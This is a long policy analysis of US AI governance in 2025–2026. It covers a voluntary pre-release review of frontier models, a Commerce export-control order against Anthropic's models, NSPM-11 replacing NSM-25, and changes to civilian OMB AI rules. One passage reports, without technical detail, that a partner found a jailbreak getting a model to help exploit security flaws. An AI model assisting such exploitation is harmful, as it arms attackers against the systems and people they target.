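- ask the government whether a model still in development was likely to be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early

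The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. A model could therefore spend up to 30 days with the government and then an unspecified time with the partners before the public gets it. The early access is partly meant for defence. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

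Trump also partly ruled out licensing. He wrote that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, so officials cannot use that section to require licenses. They can still use any powers they have under other laws, and another clause prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

### The action against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it was ordered to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign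 employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak for Fable that could make a cyber weapon work. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws.

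Anthropic later published its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The jailbreak had led Fable to show how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so early cooperation did not protect the company.

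The legal basis was uncertain too. The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without public comment, and BIS had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

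Sending a model's weights abroad would clearly be an export, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as one. But ordinary users never receive the weights, only answers to the questions they send. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein, a law professor, still thought the government had a plausible case, partly because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology.

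He was writing before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the published text, is more sceptical. Commerce restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but cut off foreigners from every country. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce might have had a firmer basis in Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights on the export control list, but the department had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

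A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

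By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, a team for joint research, and computing power for government tests. It also asked for binding rules for every developer. A few days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism.

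Some observers saw favouritism in this case. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order.

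### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction. Instead, it gave the model to about 20 partners at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

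OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. It knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had agreed to the limited release but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

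Both episodes took place before the framework in EO 14409 existed. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that officials were still discussing voluntary release standards with the companies in early July. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear at the end of the month how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether companies could really refuse.

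The administration finished the framework by 3 August and invited companies to the White House the next day to discuss it. An official confirmed this to CBS News but would not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. In mid-October, Conner could not establish which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The news site The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

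The need to keep the hacking test secret does not explain why the administration has withheld the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts or what happens if a company declines one.

The administration has been more open about a second set of promises. In late September, after a meeting with Trump, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In early December, the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) are each to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce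 a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board-level review. The published terms include no date by which the auditors must finish and no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to release a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the United States now has one in practice, because officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In Conner's view, no single step amounts to licensing, but after what happened to Anthropic, no developer can treat a government request as optional. Conner, who also wrote the October analysis of the framework,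 accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But he objects to letting a president do so in secret and without a law from Congress, because the president could favour allies or punish critics. He wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies appeal to the courts.

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also treats the events of June as a move towards licensing, but focuses on the economic concern that delays at home and restrictions on exports could help Chinese developers win customers. Trump reportedly shelved the May draft for the same reason.

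The order itself supports those who call the arrangement voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concluded from the shorter access period and the licensing clause that the administration wanted to see advanced models without having to approve them. A writer for Just Security added that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system through this order alone. He would have needed authority from a new or existing law, and EO 14409 does not rely on one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

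The two sides are partly describing different things. EO 14409 is voluntary and does not allow officials to stop a release. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used another law to impose an actual licence requirement by letter. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) took a middle position on the order alone, calling it "voluntary in form" but noting how much machinery for government review it creates.

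The best test would be a company that declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences. The nearest known case is Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable, which ended with the export-control order. The test is imperfect because Anthropic had cooperated before the launch, officials were reacting to a reported jailbreak, and the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The public evidence for licensing comes from two releases in a single month. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government handled those two models. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also describes the system since August, because that depends on a framework they cannot read.

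### The 2023 duty and the 2026 review compared

| | Reporting duty, 2023 | Review before release, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computation: 10²⁶ operations for most models, 10²³ for biological ones; separate level for clusters | Hacking ability, measured on a classified test |
| What companies provide | Information about models and computers | Access to the model itself |
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary under EO 14409; Commerce separately used export controls against Anthropic |
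| Risks covered | Weapons, hacking, loss of human control and others | Hacking |
| Agency in charge | Commerce (BIS) | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| Openness | Thresholds and proposed rule public; company reports confidential | Order public; test, threshold and framework not public |
| Power over release | None | None in the order; officials controlled who received two models in June 2026 |

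Both measures aim to let the government learn about dangerous models before the public can use them, but they differ in nearly everything else. Biden's officials collected facts about training and had no say over the resulting model, whereas Trump's officials examine a finished or nearly finished model and help choose its first users. Trump's officials are not entitled to the information about clusters, weights and future training runs that Biden wanted, and their definition would not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology.

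The reporting duty therefore counts as dropped in both July 2025 and December 2026, because no federal rule requires developers to report their training runs. It would count as "returned" only if officials were doing the old job again. That label doesn't fit government review before release either, because the review never stopped. CAISI kept testing models under its voluntary agreements. The 2026 review is closer to an expansion of that testing, with the security agencies in charge and developers facing the threat of export controls.

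This is weak evidence for Biden's particular measure but better evidence for its aim. An administration that had condemned Biden's order as the start of an onerous regime decided within seventeen months that it, too, needed to see the most capable models early. The change was mainly in the technology, since drafting began only after Anthropic announced Mythos. The decision to drop the duty had looked in July 2025 like a settled rejection of federal oversight of model developers, but by December 2026 it looked more like a judgement that the danger had not yet arrived.

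## The national security memorandum and its replacement

On 5 June 2026, three days after ordering the voluntary review of frontier models, Trump issued NSPM-11 on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It ended NSM-25 and the detailed rules that went with it. Trump kept several of Biden's aims, including fast adoption, testing and human responsibility for what AI systems do. But most of Biden's specific limits on the agencies have no published replacement, and Trump added new demands on companies that supply the agencies.

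### Biden's governance framework

Biden left the detailed rules to a companion to NSM-25 with the same date, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The AGORA database lists the text as the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The framework covered AI in "national security systems", the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified work. The budget office's memorandum M-24-10 covered AI elsewhere in government, so every federal use of AI was supposed to fall under one set of rules or the other.

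Under the framework, agencies could not use AI to:

- track or target people solely because they exercised their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex, religion, disability or similar traits
- detect a person's emotions from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
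- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the agency had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning readers
- remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Other bans named particular practices, whether or not they were already illegal. The nuclear ban covered both "informing" the president's decision and carrying it out, so it plausibly also required a human in the process that warns a president of an attack.

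Agencies could use AI for "high-impact" purposes, but only with safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, safety, rights or international norms. Examples included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, labelling someone a terrorist or an insider threat, and deploying malicious software that spreads by itself.

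An intelligence agency that wanted software to flag employees who might leak secrets first had to write down what the software was for, why it would work better than the alternatives and how it might fail. It then had to check the quality of the data, test the software in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency also had to look for biased results, train the operators, stop them from trusting the output too readily, and keep monitoring the software while it was in use. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. Because employees could lose their jobs or security clearances as a result of the output, the agency generally had to tell those affected and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human.

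Agencies had until 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's term, to start following these practices. Each needed a chief AI officer, a governance board, and officials to oversee privacy and civil liberties. The chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, for example if it seriously obstructed critical operations, but had to tell the president's national security adviser within three days.

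Agencies also had to send the adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses. Departments had to publish the number of waivers but not the inventories, so outsiders had little way to tell whether agencies complied during NSM-25's sixteen months under Trump.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

The White House text of Trump's NSPM-11 has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under adaptation, they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. They can customize AI or build their own where commercial products don't suit the mission or its security needs.

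The assurance pillar has four technical requirements, which Trump defined at the end of the memorandum. They are easiest to follow with an example, such as a program that finds warships in satellite images:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required under given conditions. The program finds the ships in the kind of images it was built for.
- Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change, including beyond those the designers intended. It still finds them through haze or when the crew has disguised them.
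- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Its developers can make it look for submarines instead.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Its operators can see that it is mistaking ferries for warships, and can fix it or switch it off.

Biden's NSM-25 defined AI safety in terms of reducing harm to individuals and society from misuse, accidents and unintended behaviour, while Trump's four terms concern how well a system serves its operators. A program for tracking peaceful protesters could meet all four, so any objection to it has to be based on the accountability pillar.

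Under that pillar, agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. Unlawful surveillance was already illegal, so this part of the ban mainly confirms that using AI does not excuse it. The word "unauthorized" might extend the ban to surveillance that the law permits but an agency's own rules forbid.

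*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays assessing the memorandum by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA. Nguyen thinks the surveillance ban doesn't settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to write the ban into law.

Trump also required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the systems agencies adopt. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes this as a departure from earlier guidance, meaning Trump's own 2025 directives. The requirement continues Biden's framework but is looser in some ways. Biden had told agencies not to use a high-impact system unless realistic tests confirmed that it worked and that its risks were under control. Trump set no such condition in NSPM-11 and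 did not ask for evaluators independent of the developers, although he ordered common test methods and plans for a test range.

Nguyen sees a bigger change, from voluntary tests at a civilian standards body to testing inside the security agencies. This contrast is partly misleading, because AISI's voluntary tests looked for dangers to the public, and NSM-25, like NSPM-11, required agencies to test the systems they meant to use.

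### New terms for AI suppliers

NSPM-11 has two provisions about suppliers that NSM-25 lacks, and both seem to come from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model the government authorized for classified networks. In contract negotiations in February 2026, the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

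After Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the administration moved to cancel the company's federal contracts. Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. In September 2026, Klare described the dispute as still in federal court.

Trump did not name any company in NSPM-11, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that the dispute had shaped the memorandum.

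The first new provision requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on.

The problem is real when the military rents AI as a service, because a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can close the account, install a different version or tighten the filters that block certain requests. A tank, by contrast, still works if its manufacturer falls out with the army. An agency could avoid this problem by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. A contract that bars the supplier from interfering may not be enough, because Trump wrote that no company should have "the capability" to interfere, and a contract alone would leave that capability in place.

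The second provision covers suppliers that resist the government's terms. As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can do so for default, when a supplier has broken its contract, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the deal. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a banned company could not easily keep selling to the government through another firm.

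Trump did not specify how many incidents make a pattern. The pillars are broad, and an administration could in principle use the ban on "ideological bias" against a company whose models it considered too left-wing. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the pillars into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

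An agency can keep a banned supplier for up to a year if national security requires it, but the agency's head must personally report the exception to the White House within 30 days. Freedberg thinks such a waiver could cover the NSA, which reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos. Under Trump, an agency needs a waiver to keep buying from a company that has resisted the government's terms, whereas under Biden it needed one, also limited to a year, to skip a safeguard.

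Shanahan thought NSPM-11 came too late to affect the lawsuits, because a judge would have to rule on what was true when Anthropic sued. But if the administration lost, it could use the memorandum to try again. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CFR assessment, asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

### Safeguards without a published successor

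In section 3(f), Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This must include the framework, which Biden's staff wrote to carry out part of NSM-25.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine | Censorship, ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Required | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Required, with a bar on high-impact systems that fail | Required |
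| High-impact uses | Minimum safeguards and a yearly inventory | Left to a later policy |
| AI officers and governance boards | Required in each agency | Left to a later policy |
| Rights | Human rights, civil rights, civil liberties and privacy | Civil liberties and privacy |
| International norms | A strategy to promote them | Not mentioned |
| Suppliers' power to disable or change systems | No equivalent | Prohibited without government approval |
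| Contracts with companies that resist the policy | No equivalent | Terminated, with limited waivers |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected four days after Trump signed the memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that Trump promised to respect constitutional rights but gave agencies little guidance on how to do so. The framework had listed what agencies could not do and the steps they had to take before risky activities, but NSPM-11 contains nothing similar.

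EPIC also objected to Trump's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", since many non-citizens in the United States have the same protections. The wording could influence how agencies write their own rules, although a memorandum cannot take those protections away and the ban on unlawful surveillance isn't limited to citizens. Non-citizens also lost the framework's ban on letting AI make final immigration decisions and its extra checks on using AI to inform them.

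The most striking omission is the nuclear rule, a public presidential rule that applied specifically to AI. Trump did not authorize anyone to hand nuclear decisions to a machine, and other nuclear policies or the memorandum's classified annex may still require human control.

Biden had told the State Department to produce a strategy by 21 February 2025 for promoting international rules on the responsible use of AI, including in war. The framework also required military AI to follow the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that the United States announced in November 2023. Trump did not renounce the declaration in NSPM-11, but he told the State Department to work with allies against threats from foreign AI instead of promoting international rules. American forces must still follow the laws of war, which do not depend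 on a memorandum.

The problem at the center of EPIC's complaint may be temporary. In section 3(c), Trump gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the structure of the committee, which is made up of officials from several agencies.

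Trump told national security agencies to follow the civilian rules where appropriate, including M-25-21, his administration's replacement for Biden's M-24-10. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (White House, 2025), still requires chief AI officers and safeguards for high-impact uses. Agencies that copied these rules closely would restore much of Biden's system, though not necessarily his list of prohibited uses.

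Trump nevertheless ended the old rules at once, without waiting for the new ones. Agencies may have kept following their internal policies in the meantime, since he told them to update those only after the new guidance came out.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Biden's framework did not cover autonomous weapons. Those fall under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 under President Obama and reissued in January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The original version had already lasted through Trump's first term.

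The directive sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), it also makes certain senior officials responsible for overseeing the development, testing and use of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its review process.

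Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive so that it would respect the chain of command and keep up with AI's fast-changing abilities, and told him to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force, because the software can do most of the deciding.

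Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, worried that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what protections there would be if the Pentagon fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force. Horowitz was less concerned about the order itself. He wrote that people had expected an update and that it made sense given how fast the technology was changing, but that what mattered was what the new version contained.

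The Pentagon is meanwhile preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January, and the command is supposed to start operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

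### The documents due in September and October 2026

The 90-day deadline was 3 September 2026 and the 120-day deadline was 3 October. The main documents on AI governance and weapons were:

| Document | Due | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | No known release by early December |
| Governance policy for national security systems | 3 September | No known release by early December |
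| Annex to NSPM-11 | 3 September | Classified, so publication is unlikely |
| Strategy for AI risk management, with basic security practices | 3 October | The White House reviews it before publication |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | The White House reviews them; publication only "where appropriate" |

In the week of the first deadline, commentary in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still treated the revision of the weapons directive as a future opportunity for the Pentagon. No release is known, but officials may have met the deadline without publishing the documents. The October deadlines were for sending drafts to the White House and set no date for publication.

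The delay matters most for the governance policy. Biden's officials published their framework on the day he signed NSM-25, so critics could check his promises against the detailed rules. Six months after Trump signed NSPM-11, outsiders still could not make the same comparison for his memorandum.

Congress is also setting rules. The legal research group LawAI reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models it uses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that committee drafts of the following year's act include provisions on autonomous weapons, and that a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject by July 2026. Unlike anything in either memorandum, these requirements would bind a later president unless Congress changed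 them.

### Continuity or change

The administration presented NSPM-11 as a complete break from NSM-25. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House says NSM-25 burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered "dangerous single-vendor dependencies".

The first charge has some basis. Biden's framework told chief AI officers to "promote equity and inclusion" in AI governance and required agencies to check whether high-impact systems worked worse for some demographic groups. But these provisions were a small part of a document mostly about testing, training and oversight.

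The second charge is hard to reconcile with NSM-25, which did not favour a single supplier. Biden asked officials to recommend purchasing rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and make it easier for inexperienced companies to compete. The Pentagon may have come to depend on Claude because it was the first model of its kind on classified networks. According to the White House's own fact sheet, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies for those networks in May 2026, while the memorandum was still in force.

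Horowitz concluded that NSPM-11 shows "more continuity than change on actual AI policy". His main evidence was that both memoranda keep people in the chain of command responsible for what AI does, a principle that experts from both parties have supported for years. He doubted, however, that this White House would follow the principle in practice. Horowitz knows the subject well but has some stake in it, since he served in Biden's Pentagon and, as Inside Defense reported at the time, led the 2023 update of the weapons directive.

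*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a much larger change, a "decisive shift in posture" from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare, by contrast, thought the administration had become more cautious. The two accounts reach opposite conclusions largely because Klare compared NSPM-11 with Trump's 2025 policies, while *Speed Over Caution* compared it with Biden's.

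Horowitz is mostly right about the goals. Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, buy it from many companies, test it and keep humans responsible. Both memoranda cover hiring, computing power and the theft of American models. EPIC has the better case on the safeguards, at least judging by the published rules. In 2025, an intelligence agency lawyer who wanted to stop a plan to infer people's religion from face scans could cite a sentence that banned it. By December 2026 that sentence was gone, and the lawyer would have to rely on general law, the agency's own policy or a document the public cannot see.

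### The grades

| Measure | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption, from several suppliers | Kept | Recast |
| Testing of the agencies' own AI systems | Kept | Recast |
| Human responsibility through the chain of command | Kept | Recast |
| Bans on unlawful surveillance and suppression of speech | Kept | Recast, with less detail |
| Other prohibited uses, including the nuclear rule | Kept | Dropped |
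| High-impact safeguards, inventories and AI officers | Kept | Dropped, pending a replacement policy |
| Civil-rights and human-rights protections | Kept | Dropped |
| Promotion of international norms | Kept | Dropped |
| Directive 3000.09 | Kept | Kept, pending a revision |

The July 2025 grades cover only official texts. The grade for high-impact safeguards is the least certain of the December grades. It would change to "recast" if officials have already issued a policy with similar safeguards, and to "returned" if they adopt one after a period without any. The weapons directive counts as kept because Trump ordered an update without cancelling the 2023 version, and there is no known replacement.

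The parts of NSM-25 that Trump kept in a new form are better evidence of robustness than the memorandum's survival in 2025, which could have been due to neglect. When his administration wrote a new policy in June 2026, it chose to include testing and human responsibility again. Both also help commanders, who need weapons and software that work, so an administration focused on military strength had good reason to keep them. The parts it dropped mostly protected people outside the chain of command, such as immigrants, civilians in foreign wars and people under surveillance.

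## Civilian agencies' use of AI and protections against discrimination

In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies to follow the civilian rules on AI where appropriate. Those rules had changed surprisingly little since Biden. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, writes them for the agencies that pay benefits, treat veterans and screen travellers. In April 2025 OMB replaced Biden's versions but kept most of the offices, inventories and tests they required. Far fewer of Biden's measures against discrimination survived, both in these rules and in the guidance that other agencies had written for employers, landlords and lenders.

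### The four budget-office memoranda

Biden's OMB issued two memoranda on AI in 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (M-24-10) covered how agencies use AI, and *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18) covered how they buy it. On 3 April 2025, Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, replaced them with M-25-21 on use and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) on purchasing.

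Under both administrations, every agency must have a chief AI officer, and the largest agencies also need a board of senior officials to oversee AI. By July 2024 at least 57 agencies had appointed an officer, according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a comparison by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Vought kept the post but changed its emphasis. Biden's officers had to promote "equity and inclusion" in AI governance, while Trump's are to "champion their agency's AI goals".

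The rules on waivers are nearly identical. A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must make the decision personally and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. M-24-10 already required agencies to disclose waivers publicly, though Brookings counts this requirement as new in 2025.

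The biggest change is in how agencies classify risky uses of AI. Biden's memo, M-24-10, had separate classes for "rights-impacting" AI, which affects matters such as civil liberties, jobs or access to public services, and "safety-impacting" AI, which affects matters such as human life or critical infrastructure. M-25-21 merges them into one class, "high-impact" AI. M-24-10 required some safeguards, including tests for discrimination, only for rights-impacting uses. The merged class has a single list of safeguards, which does not include those tests.

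In the White House (2025) announcement of the new memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Brookings found the continuity between the two sets of memoranda more striking than the change. The Federation of American Scientists also found them similar but described Trump's version as more flexible and more dependent on the agencies.

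### A benefit claim under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency buys software that reads disability claims and recommends whether to approve them. Decisions about benefits are on both administrations' lists of uses that agencies should presume to be risky, so the agency would normally have to carry out these checks:

| Check | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written assessment of purpose, benefits, data and risks | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
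| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Review by someone who did not develop the system | Required | Required |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Comparison of accuracy across demographic groups | Required | Not required |
| Search for data that could stand in for race, age or similar traits | Required | Not required |
| Notice to claimants when use of the AI leads to a denial | Required | Not required |
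| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choice of a human instead of the AI | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Public involvement | Consultation with affected communities | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate |

The agency must still describe any data it holds on protected groups, plan how to prevent "unlawful discrimination", and monitor the software in use for possible violations of civil rights law. But it no longer has to measure whether the software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. For example, software trained mostly on records written in English might wrongly reject more claims that rely on translated doctors' notes, and a good average score could hide the difference.

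Losing the notice also weakens the appeal, because a claimant who does not know that software recommended the denial has less reason to question how that software worked.

Under Biden, an agency could not use an AI system unless the expected benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Trump's memorandum requires an agency to stop using a system if it cannot adequately reduce the risks, but has no general test that weighs benefits against them. It also exempts small, temporary pilots from the safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer approves them.

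### The "principal basis" test

All these checks depend on whether the agency classifies the software as risky. Under both memoranda, AI is risky if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Under M-24-10, agencies also had to presume that AI used for a listed sensitive purpose was risky if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.

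If a human examiner reads the software's recommendation along with the rest of the claim, the software has probably influenced the outcome significantly. The agency could still argue that the software was only one factor among several. Human involvement does not automatically exempt a system, but it makes that argument easier.

Overruling the presumption has also become simpler. Under Biden, only the chief AI officer could do it, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now another official can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the decision only on request. The list of sensitive uses is also shorter and no longer includes election systems, emotion-detection software, copying a person's voice without consent, or child custody recommendations, although these uses can still meet the general definition.

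FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they judged, on review, not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the test of whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, thought the test might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She argued that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one.

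Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) found that two parts of the Department of Homeland Security apply the test for high-impact AI differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that systems were not high-impact if their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled its systems high-impact while noting that their output was not the sole basis for decisions.

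The practical effect so far seems moderate. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky under Biden, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test for more than half of the 32. Eight other uses gained the label.

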